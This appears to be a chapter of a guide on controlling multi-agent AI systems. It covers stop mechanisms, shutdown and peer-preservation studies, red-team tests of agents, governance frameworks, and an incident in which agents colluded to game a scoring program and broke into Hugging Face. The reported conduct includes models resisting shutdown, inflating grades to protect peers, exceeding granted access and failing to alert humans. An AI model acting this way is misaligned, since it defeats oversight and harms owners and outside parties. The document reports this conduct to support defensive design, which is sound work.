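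The defence company Anduril has a stricter rule for its own systems. According to Anduril's *CancelTask*, a task that hasn't yet gone to an agent ends immediately. Once an agent has the task, the agent decides whether it can be cancelled, and if it can't, the agent must report a rejection and explain why. A buyer could ask its suppliers for the same rule, because a rejection reported at 14:01 leaves time to telephone.

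### Can an agent learn to avoid being stopped?

An agent that learns from experience may come to avoid situations in which people stop it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. Half the time the robot goes outside, it rains, and a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes then earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners still want the boxes brought in.

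Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of a part of the world it is learning about. At each step, the agent's actual behaviour is a mixture:

θI × (interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (the agent's own policy).

Here I is 1 if someone has pressed the stop button and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that pressing it takes effect. The interruption policy is what the agent does when stopped, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. An agent is safely interruptible if, as it gains experience, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

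Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard methods. Q-learning values an action on the assumption that the best available action will follow it. Sarsa bases the value on the action that actually follows, even if an interruption forced it.

In the example behind their proof, task A earns 1 per step but exposes the agent to interruptions, and task B earns 0.9 without that risk. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, A is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 and B is worth 1.8. If someone presses the button whenever possible and at least half the presses take effect, A is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to choose B, where nobody can interrupt it, while Q-learning still chooses A. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by updating its estimates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption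 imposed.

The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, so at first the button can't always work. One permitted setting is θ = 1 − 1/√n, where θ is the probability that a press takes effect and n is the number of times the agent has been in the situation. That probability is 50 per cent after four visits, 90 per cent after 100 and 99 per cent after 10,000. An emergency stop for payments has to work the first time, so the company would have to train such an agent where a failed stop does no harm.

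The results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. This assumption fails for a purchasing agent, which can't return to the situation before a payment. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for worlds where mistakes may be permanent, but it applies to an idealised agent that no real computer could run. They leave open whether the approach works for policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly without estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly train language models this way. Scheduled stops are another open problem, because an agent that knows it will stop at 2 a.m. should prepare by finishing or withdrawing its offers.

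When several agents are learning, one can learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, even though Bob has never interrupted it. Adam is then afraid to brake when it snows.

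El Mhamdi and colleagues require that agents keep trying every combination of actions, and that what an agent learns from a given situation and action doesn't depend on how likely interruptions are. They can't require each agent to approach its best policy, because what is best depends on what the others do. Q-learning meets both requirements when agents can observe everyone's actions, but not when they see only their own.

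For example, suppose two agents each get a reward of 1 if they choose the same number, 0 or 1. The second agent prefers 1 and tries 0 in only 10 per cent of rounds. If interruptions then force it to choose 1 half the time, that falls to 5 per cent. The first agent now gets half as much reward on average when it chooses 0, and it can't tell why.

The remedy is to tell all the agents after every step whether any of them was interrupted, so that they can ignore the steps with interruptions. This may discard a lot of experience. If people interrupt each agent in 10 per cent of steps, independently, five agents can use 0.9⁵ = 59 per cent of their steps, but fifty agents can use only 0.5 per cent. Ignoring steps can also mislead the agents if people interrupt because of what has just happened. If the office manager interrupts whenever a supplier raises its price, the agents will learn that suppliers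 never raise prices. The proof excludes this case by assuming that interruptions depend only on the situation before the agents act. It also covers only agents that keep their estimates in a table, not neural networks.

### Do language models comply with a shutdown?

A deployed language model's weights don't normally change each time someone stops it, so these theorems have little direct bearing on it. But its training may already have made it less likely to leave a task unfinished. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

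Instructions to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's figure was still 67 per cent when it was told to comply even if this interrupted its task. It fell to 2 per cent when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence that AI systems will resist shutdown when the stakes are catastrophic, because it comes from a single study of one harmless task and most of the resistance came from one model. Thorstad also cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, who eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply. The resistance did not return even when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. On this reading, the models had two conflicting instructions and prioritized the task, and they showed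 no sign of wanting to survive.

That matters for predicting what future models will do, but less for the finance manager, whose stop fails in either case. The experiments show that when a stop is sent as text, the rest of the agent's context can outweigh it. The harness should therefore enforce the stop and use messages only to tell the agent how to clean up.

Other experiments tested whether models protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted without instruction to prevent another model's shutdown, at rates of up to 99 per cent. The only information they had about the other model was how it had behaved towards them in the past, and they protected cooperative models more often than uncooperative ones.

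*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) gives more detail on seven of the models. In some scenarios, a model had to grade another agent's work, and a low grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. Some models raised the grades. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when a peer was present and in 1 per cent when it was alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would shut a peer down, which is much easier for a company to handle than a false grade.

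Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the cause is unknown. Role-playing is one possibility, and the set-up may have encouraged it. The scenarios took place at a fictional company called OpenBrain, also the name of the leading laboratory in *AI 2027*, a widely read story about AI escaping human control.

Tests in more realistic settings found much less resistance. In four settings where Elstner gave agents reasons to scheme, such as preserving themselves, the rate of scheming was near zero, except for 3 per cent in one setting with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Prompts written to provoke scheming could raise the rate greatly, but prompts taken from working products rarely did. Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, gave Gemini models opportunities to scheme while they worked on Google's research code. The models did not scheme unless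 the prompts encouraged it or gave them a hidden goal. Krakovna and colleagues were testing their employer's models, but they also checked whether the models suspected a test and found that this was rare.

These results don't directly contradict the study of peer-preservation. Song's prompts didn't stress the importance of the task either, but neither realistic test reports a setting in which an agent had to decide a peer's fate. A company can't infer its own agents' failure rate from any of these studies, but it can run stop drills. If 300 drills in a row succeed, the company can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of stops fail under those conditions.

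### Who may stop the system, and who may restart it?

The company could give the right to stop everything to any agent, to a designated monitor or only to humans. More holders make silence less likely but needless stops more likely. Suppose that a real emergency arises on one day in 200 and costs $10,000 if nobody stops the system in time, while a needless stop costs $200. Each of the five agents would notice 60 per cent of emergencies and would stop the system needlessly on 1 per cent of days. The average cost per day is then:

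| Who may stop the system | Needless stops | Missed emergencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent, with independent errors | $9.80 | $0.51 | $10.31 |
| Any agent, if all miss the same emergencies | $9.80 | $20.00 | $29.80 |
| One agent as monitor | $2.00 | $20.00 | $22.00 |
| A program that notices 90 per cent | $2.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| Humans only, who notice 30 per cent in time | $0 | $35.00 | $35.00 |

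Giving every agent the right to stop the system works well only if the agents detect different problems, and copies of one model often don't. A program that measures payments per hour is a better monitor than another agent, especially since an agent may avoid shutting down a peer. But a program can't detect what it doesn't measure, such as an odd sentence in an invoice, so the agents should still be able to raise an alarm.

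Anyone who can influence an agent may also be able to stop it. A supplier that has lost an order could hide a fake emergency in its next quote and halt the office's purchasing for a day. Agno lets callers with limited access cancel only work they started. This protects agents from malicious stops, but it also means that an agent that sees a colleague paying a false invoice cannot stop the payment.

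A better compromise is to let agents make only small stops. Any agent in the purchasing system could hold a single order or payment until a person has looked at it. If nobody looks within a working day, the harness cancels the order, because letting it go ahead would defeat the purpose of the hold. Wider stops need a holder who is harder to fool:

| Stop | Who may order it | Who may end it |
|---|---|---|
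| Hold one order or payment | Any agent | Office manager for orders, finance manager for payments |
| Revoke an agent's authority | Whoever granted it, or anyone above them | The same person or agent, with a new grant |
| Pause all orders and payments | Monitoring program or either manager | Finance manager |
| Shut down the system | Either manager | Both managers together |

Either manager can shut the system down, but restarting it takes both, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a premature restart. An agent can't release an order it has put on hold, and the monitoring program can't end a pause it has ordered, because an attacker who controlled either one could then undo the stop. Relying on people to end a stop can cause delays. If the finance manager is asleep when the monitoring program needlessly pauses all orders at 3 a.m., the office buys nothing until morning. A hospital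 using similar agents to order medicines would therefore need someone on call.

Machinery standards also require a separate action to restart a machine after its emergency stop is reset. The purchasing system should likewise stay stopped after the stop button is released, until the managers start the agents. Before they do, they need answers from the bank about the $2,075 and from the supplier about the desks. They should also issue new grants and leave the old ones revoked, because someone may have copied the old credentials while the system was down.

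## Do AI agents respect the limits and roles they are given?

Once the managers restart the purchasing system, the gateway again checks every order and payment. Much else depends on text the models read. The sourcing agents take suppliers from the coordinator because their instructions tell them to, and only the coordinator's instructions keep it from obeying a supplier that claims to speak for the office manager. Such rules work if developers have trained the models to rank messages correctly and the models keep to that ranking when someone tries to talk them out of it.

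### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of October 2025, sets out a "chain of command" with six levels:

- root rules, set by OpenAI, which no message can override;
- system instructions, which only OpenAI can give;
- developer instructions, from whoever builds an application on the model;
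- user instructions;
- guidelines, which context alone can override;
- no authority, which covers tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

Under the chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec, a higher-level instruction overrides a lower-level one, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described the chain of command as the core of the spec.

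The list has no level for other agents. A message's rank depends on the role the application assigns to it, so the same words can be an order or just information. If the harness delivers the coordinator's request to a sourcing agent as a user message, the sourcing agent should obey it. If the sourcing agent's answer comes back as a tool result, it has no authority, and the coordinator should ignore a line in it such as "now pay the deposit" unless someone higher up has told it to follow such results. A coordinator's authority over sub-agents therefore depends on how the harness labels its messages. If a developer passes on suppliers' emails as user messages, every supplier gets the authority of a user.

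Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also ranks principals by role. Its three kinds of principal for the model Claude are Anthropic itself, the operators who build on the model, and the end users. An orchestrator that runs on Claude counts as the operator or user of its sub-agents, and the results they return count as information rather than instructions.

Under the constitution, when an agent relays an approval it had no authority to give itself, the recipient should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, and check it if the consequences are serious. This applies attenuation to approvals. For example, if a sourcing agent writes that the finance manager has agreed to a $900 deposit, the payments agent still doesn't know whether the manager agreed, because the message could be mistaken or deliberately misleading.

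OpenAI's Model Spec asks more of agents that work alone for a long time. The agent and the user should first agree on a scope, which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the costs and side effects the user will accept, and the points at which the agent must pause. The Spec suggests recording this in fields such as allowed tools, latest time and maximum cost. Every scope needs a shutdown timer, and when it expires the agent does nothing until someone confirms a new scope. The agent may start sub-agents only with explicit authorisation, and must make sure they follow the same scope and any later changes to it, including a request to stop.

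"The same scope" is weaker than it sounds because it allows a sub-agent as much authority as its parent, whereas attenuation would encourage the parent to pass on only what the task needs. It also doesn't divide a budget, so three sub-agents could each keep to the limit and together spend three times the limit. Similarly, sub-agents in a test version of OpenAI's multi-agent feature share the main agent's model and available tools, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, so a sub-agent that only needs to read quotes can also place orders if the main agent can.

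Both documents describe how the models should behave. OpenAI concedes that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how far they follow it. Tests with fixed prompts leave out most of what can happen to an agent that has an inbox and runs for weeks.

### Whom do agents obey?

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation in February 2026. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents, each with an email account, access to the chat service Discord and a virtual computer. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. The agents could use any tool on their computers and rewrite their own instructions, so nearly all the limits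 on them existed only as text.

The agents carried out most requests from people who had no connection with the owner, as long as the requests did not look harmful. They listed files, ran commands and moved data even when the owner had nothing to gain. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was short, and Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine of them.

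Agents often refused a request but still gave the requester another way to get what they wanted. An agent called Doug declined to arrange a meeting with its owner but gave away the owner's private email address. Another, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number, then forwarded the whole email that contained it. The agents seem to have judged the wording of a request rather than what information it would release. A restriction attached to the information itself, like the labels in Wu and Gong's system, wouldn't depend on how someone asks.

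Asking for confirmation also failed when the agent, Ash, asked the wrong person. A researcher who didn't own Ash emailed it a secret and wanted the message deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it proposed resetting its entire email set-up, asked her twice whether she was sure, and went ahead. She had no authority to approve the reset, because the email set-up belonged to Ash's owner. He couldn't use it until he reinstalled it by hand, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

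A researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash by taking the owner's display name in a channel where Ash had already refused them. Ash noticed that the researcher's permanent user number hadn't changed, and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the researcher as its owner. Ash followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings and to give the researcher administrative access.

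Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user number into the agent's instructions. It would be safer still for the harness to compare the numbers and present a message as the owner's only if they match, because that check doesn't depend on what the agent remembers in a given channel. The check only works on services that have user numbers. An email address or a voice on the telephone is harder to verify.

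In another case, the agents refused for a poor reason. A researcher wrote to Doug and a second agent, Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that a thief had taken over his accounts. Both suspected a trick and refused. But they checked his story by messaging the Discord account that the thief had supposedly taken over, and they trusted the reply. If the story had been true, the thief would have given the same reply. Each agent then took the other's agreement as support, although it added no evidence because both relied on the same account.

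### Loops and warnings

The researchers also tried four times to trap agents in a loop. In the first attempt, they asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and it checked for about three minutes and stopped. In a second version, each check changed one of the files. Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the set-up was complete. In the third attempt, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages for those of a copy of itself, but corrected the mistake after about six minutes.

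In the fourth and most successful attempt, someone who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages, and they were still doing so at least nine days later. They had used about 60,000 tokens by then, which comes to $3 at the price Willison applied to OpenAI's mathematics agents, about $50 per million tokens. No sensible spending limit would have caught the exchange. A test for lack of progress might have missed it too, because the agents had begun to design a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. An expiry date on the original request would have ended the exchange.

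Contact between agents also did some good. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file; Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner later reminded them to deal with their emails, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the same person was making the same series of requests to both of them, apparently to probe their systems. Mira agreed to stop complying and asked the owner how cautious to be in future. Neither agent had been told to compare the requests they received, and the pattern was easier to recognise from both accounts together.

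A channel that agents use for true warnings can also spread false ones. After the two weeks, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and reported an emergency, claiming that a named person was trying to harm him. Ash sent the accusation to everyone on its mailing list. A company can limit this danger by restricting what a warning can trigger. In the purchasing system, for example, agents can put only single orders or payments on hold.

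### What a collection of chosen cases can show

Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and a single success proves that a weakness exists. They didn't try to estimate how often agents fail. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded, and the group didn't record every failed attempt. A company therefore can't tell from these cases whether one impostor in three would get through or one in three hundred.

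A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. A researcher tried to gain privileges with more than 14 variations of a fake administrator's command, and the agent rejected them all. Even if 14 such attempts had been independent, their failure would be consistent with a success rate of up to 19 per cent.

The cases also don't support a comparison between Kimi and Claude, because the agents on the two models faced different attackers with different tricks. People triggered most of the agents' actions, and bugs in OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agents, often kept scheduled tasks from starting. The models are several generations old, but the kinds of weakness the cases show are likely to persist, above all that an agent that learns who its owner is from text can be persuaded that someone else is its owner.

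### Roles that agents gave themselves

In Shapira's experiment, people had assigned an owner to every agent. In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally tested what agents do when nobody has given any of them authority over the others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI's premises examining the records. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages during a security test, and about 700 of them went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

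Each agent had its own task, and many tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents that found each other shared an interest in getting the scoring program to pass them anyway. About 95 per cent of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had no orchestrator and no ranks.

A hierarchy still formed. The agent that had started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more of its own budget left. The newcomer began assigning work and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. The agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

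In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this agent had real authority but no formal authority. Under OpenAI's published rules, the other agents should have given its messages no authority unless someone with authority had said otherwise. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they treated such messages as instructions. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate this possibility.

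Some agents even followed requests that would probably make them fail their own tasks. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to run experiments that would inform the other agents. One agent agreed, then tried to delay its experiment by two hours. After another agent reminded it of its promise, it apparently decided to go ahead.

But orders explain only part of what happened. Most agents joined the break-in because the project suited their own aim. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour identified information about the scoring program as a motive for 97 of them, and an assignment or a division of labour as a motive for 25.

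### Owners, holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents developed a few customs to avoid getting in each other's way. An owner was the agent responsible for a file or job. Agents used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone for now, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to call for work to end. These customs resemble the single owners, locks and vetoes that designers use, but no software enforced them. Between 7 and 13 July, the board received about 3,800 messages about coordination.

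The custom of ownership held up in one difficult case. A team's plan to cheat the scoring program depended on a shared file that only one agent was allowed to write. The file vanished, and its owner didn't answer. A teammate had a copy and weighed whether to restore it, writing in its reasoning, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It recalled that another agent had waited before acting in a similar emergency, so it announced a countdown and put its copy in place when nobody objected. The owner eventually returned, thanked the teammate for taking over and left the file alone.

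One agent obeyed a veto made on ethical grounds. It was considering emailing a real person to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the other agents for "CONSENT or VETO". One of them vetoed the email because it amounted to manipulating an outsider, and the first agent dropped the idea. Both agents were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face at the time, and neither stopped it.

In another case, an agent offered a veto that the others had little chance to use. It announced a riskier plan and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds. Nobody replied, so it proceeded. Like the countdown, this veto window treated silence as consent, which is reasonable only if the others had time to read the message. If an agent checks its messages every five minutes, it has a 13 per cent chance of seeing a given proposal within 40 seconds. With three such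 agents checking at independent times, the chance that at least one sees it is still only 35 per cent. With a five-minute window, all three would see it, though they would need more time to think.

Holds were the least reliable. One agent found that somebody had changed shared code despite its HOLD, so a job about to run would have done the wrong thing. It suspected someone "reckless or malign" and set out to restore the code. Another agent noticed many others breaking a hold and decided to keep to it anyway. An unenforced hold puts the agents that respect it at a disadvantage, since they wait while the others carry on.

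Signatures were the last measure the agents adopted. Anyone could post on the board under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. To tell real approvals from false ones, agents published public keys next to their names and signed important messages with the matching private keys. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages.

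Signatures worked when agents checked them, and several agents did so before acting on a message. But one agent considered verifying, noted that the message looked signed, ran the script without checking the signature, and reported that it had acted on signed authority. Even a verified signature showed only that the message came from whoever had first claimed the name. It couldn't show that the sender had the right to approve the action, and nobody on this board had that right.

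These cases don't show how often each custom worked. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. They warn that the summaries may exaggerate how well the agents were coordinated, and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The surviving messages are good evidence that the customs existed, but the reasons for the customs are less certain.

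### Good order for a purpose nobody authorised

Many of the agents respected roles but ignored the limits of their task. They recognised that the attack was outside those limits, and one wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, one agent refused to take part for ethical reasons. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using access it wasn't supposed to have. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in.

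Coordination made this worse. A lone agent with an impossible task would have run out of budget. Having owners and assignments let hundreds of agents divide the work, and Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability couldn't have reached alone. For a company, the fact that agents keep to their roles and honour one another's vetoes is evidence that the system is under control only if a principal assigned those roles and approved the agents' shared aim.

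The agents also didn't act as a check on one another by calling for human help. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task. Another saw evidence of a serious breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some agents instead posted warnings on the message board, treating the other agents as the authority to report to.

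Developers could easily give agents a reporting tool and an instruction to use it, but the incident can't show whether the agents would have used it. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to become whistleblowers on their own initiative, which an agent might read as a reason to keep quiet. But telling the people in charge of a test what is happening in it is different from whistleblowing, and the Spec also asks agents to keep their work easy for authorised people to monitor. A developer who wants such reports should explain the difference to the agents.

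### Rules in a prompt and rules outside the model

Neither episode shows how a written rule compares with an enforced one, because Shapira's agents had hardly any enforced limits and the software meant to isolate OpenAI's agents had a hole.

*Institutional AI* (2026) made the comparison in a simulated Cournot market, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Firms in such a market have an incentive to limit output together. Suppose two agents sell lamps that cost $10 each to make, and the price in dollars is 130 minus the number of lamps the two produce in a day. If they compete, each makes 40 lamps, the price is $50 and each earns $1,600. If both cut output to 30 lamps, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800 at the customers' expense.

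The experiment put agents in such a market under three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion, and the second added a written ban to the agents' prompts. The third used a "governance graph", a public document that lists the states an agent can be in, the penalties that move it from one state to another and the ways back to good standing. Software outside the agents looked for signs of coordination, applied the penalties and kept a log whose earlier entries nobody could change.

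| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | No reliable improvement | 5.6% |
| Average severity of collusion | 3.1 | No reliable improvement | 1.8 |

Each regime had 90 runs across six combinations of models, some of them from different developers. Severe collusion fell from 45 runs to five.

The lamp example suggests why. Holding back earns each agent an extra $200 a day. A ban in the prompt doesn't change that gain, and the model has to weigh the ban against its instruction to make money. If the software detects collusion half the time and imposes a $500 fine, the fines average $250 a day, which is more than the agent gains by holding back.

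Enforcement is easier in this setting, however, because a simulation records exactly how much each agent produces, while a real regulator or office manager sees only part of what agents do. Fines also work because these agents are pursuing profit, which isn't true of an agent that buys chairs.

The experiment also tested only one fixed ban, and wording can matter a great deal. In the shutdown tests, Grok 4 usually resisted even when told to comply, but rarely resisted once its instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else. Because the graph was public, the agents also knew more precisely what would count against them, and this information, rather than the penalties, may explain part of the improvement.

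Heng's much smaller test avoids some of these problems. Its agents reliably kept to a shared limit only when the harness blocked further command runs. In both experiments, limits were more reliable when the model didn't have to choose to respect them.

Practitioners give the same advice. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an association of AI developers, points companies to controls that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as isolated environments and the narrowest access that the task allows. In *How to Curb GPT's Ambition to Become a Leader*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone's main agent had a full list of which agent was responsible for what, along with an instruction not to concern itself with it. A reply recommends removing the list and having a script start the sub-agents with fixed instructions that the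 main agent can't alter. Shan and colleagues similarly allowed only one agent to write to the shared record.

For the failures described above, a company could replace or back up the written rule as follows:

| Failure | Rule in a prompt | Rule outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| An agent obeys a stranger or an impostor | Obey only your owner | The harness treats a message as an instruction only if it comes from the owner's account number |
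| Two agents answer each other for days | Stop when the exchange is no longer useful | The channel closes after 50 messages or on a set date |
| An agent changes something on hold | Respect a HOLD | The storage system refuses changes until an authorised person or agent lifts the hold |
| A veto window is too short to use | Leave others time to object | The action can't start until a named approver answers or a minimum period ends |
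| An agent acts on an unverified approval | Check signatures | The gateway checks the signature and whether the signer may approve this action |
| No agent tells a human | Report anything outside the task | Software copies messages between agents to a monitor that alerts a person |

The last row is the weakest, because software can pass on what agents write but can't make them volunteer information. A monitor also has to recognise a problem in tens of thousands of messages full of abbreviations the agents invented.

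Some rules can only be written as instructions in the prompt. For example, no program can tell exactly when an exchange stops being useful, so a channel that closes after 50 messages will sometimes cut off a discussion that needed 60. A written rule is still worth having in such cases, since Ash stopped checking its files without any outside limit. The enforced limit can then be loose enough to take effect only when the written rule has failed.

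An enforced rule also covers only the routes its designer thought of. OpenAI's agents communicated through software that existed for another purpose, so a ban on sending each other messages would not have stopped them. A company can test for such gaps before agents find them. It can give a harmless code word to one of two test agents that should be isolated, and tell it to pass the word to the other by any means inside the test system. If the word arrives, the isolation depends on the agents following their instructions.

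## What do governance frameworks for AI agents ask for?

Government bodies and standards groups have written several frameworks for AI agents that a company can consult when deciding which limits to enforce. A company running purchasing agents will look for limits on what each agent may decide, a rule for conflicts between agents, and conditions for stopping.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Singapore launched the first version in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to a law firm's note, Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies.

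The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The report that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government, dated 10 August, describes possible controls for each kind of failure and leaves the company to choose among them.

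The least finished document is the *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, which Bucci and Lu wrote for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a developer of digital identity standards. It is a version 0.1 editor's draft with the status "Pre-Draft", and its abstract still contains the placeholder "add text here".

| Document | Limits on authority | Conflicts between agents | Stop conditions |
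|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA, version 1.5 | Recommendation: authority should generally be "scoped, time- or session-bound, non-transferable" | Mention: "Agents optimising different goals can come into conflict" | Recommendation: procedures to "take agents offline"; refuse actions when nobody can approve them |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Recommendation: "Prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges" | Recommendation: several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and a human as well when stakes are high | Recommendation: agents "stop and escalate issues to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios" |
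| Reid and colleagues | Option: "agents cannot delegate beyond their current authority" | Option, between organisations: agreed arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods | Option: a shutdown that reaches sub-agents, time limits and automatic pauses |
| Bucci and Lu, early draft | Recommendation: authority "limited to the minimum scope necessary for the intended purpose" | Mention: organisations may interpret the same delegation differently | Recommendation: refuse any action that the system can't verify as authorised |

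None of these entries is a legal requirement. The six agencies use words such as "prohibit" and "require", but in lists headed "Recommended best practices".

### Limits on authority

All four documents support least privilege, the principle that an agent should get only the access its task needs. They differ on which tasks agents should be given. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which seems to rule out a payments agent with access to the bank. IMDA, by contrast, presents an agent that runs a company's payroll as an example of good controls.

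That agent belongs to Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the director of human resources issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential. If salaries come to $500,000 and the margin is 2 per cent, the agent can transfer at most $510,000, whatever anyone writes in its context. This account comes from the company and gives no error rate, but the cap doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

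IMDA recommends such system-level controls over instructions in a prompt, especially for higher-risk actions. Version 1.5 added an overview of how to choose between them. This advice is consistent with the experiments in which agents reliably kept to a limit only when software enforced it.

The documents differ on delegation. If authority is non-transferable, as IMDA generally recommends, a sourcing agent can't start a helper and let it place an order. The coordinator or a person would have to give the helper its own grant. Reid and colleagues, and Bucci and Lu, allow an agent to delegate as long as authority shrinks at each step (attenuation). IMDA also has a rule of thumb that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. Like Huawei's overlay, this is weaker than attenuation, because it compares an agent's permissions only with those of the person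 at the top of the chain.

The six agencies' provision on delegation is ambiguous. It would prohibit agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". This could mean that every delegation needs approval, a timer and a record, or that an agent may delegate without approval if it sets a timer and keeps a record. Under the second reading, a sourcing agent could start fifty helpers for an hour each. A company that adopts the provision has to decide which reading to follow.

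The agencies are clearer about when to check authority. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, because the logs attribute the actions to a trusted agent. The scenario shows why a gateway should check every call, and why logging which agent acted isn't enough to identify who was behind the action.

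Both government frameworks refer to other organisations' guidance for technical detail. The six agencies recommend aligning controls for agents with the zero trust architecture of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. Zero trust means verifying every request, including those from inside the company's network. For threats such as tampering with an agent's memory, IMDA refers to guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. Reid and colleagues cite OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on checking authority again at each privileged action, particularly after a handoff or a delay. These principles help a company decide whether an agent may act, but not which of two authorised agents should prevail.

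### Do conflicts get less attention?

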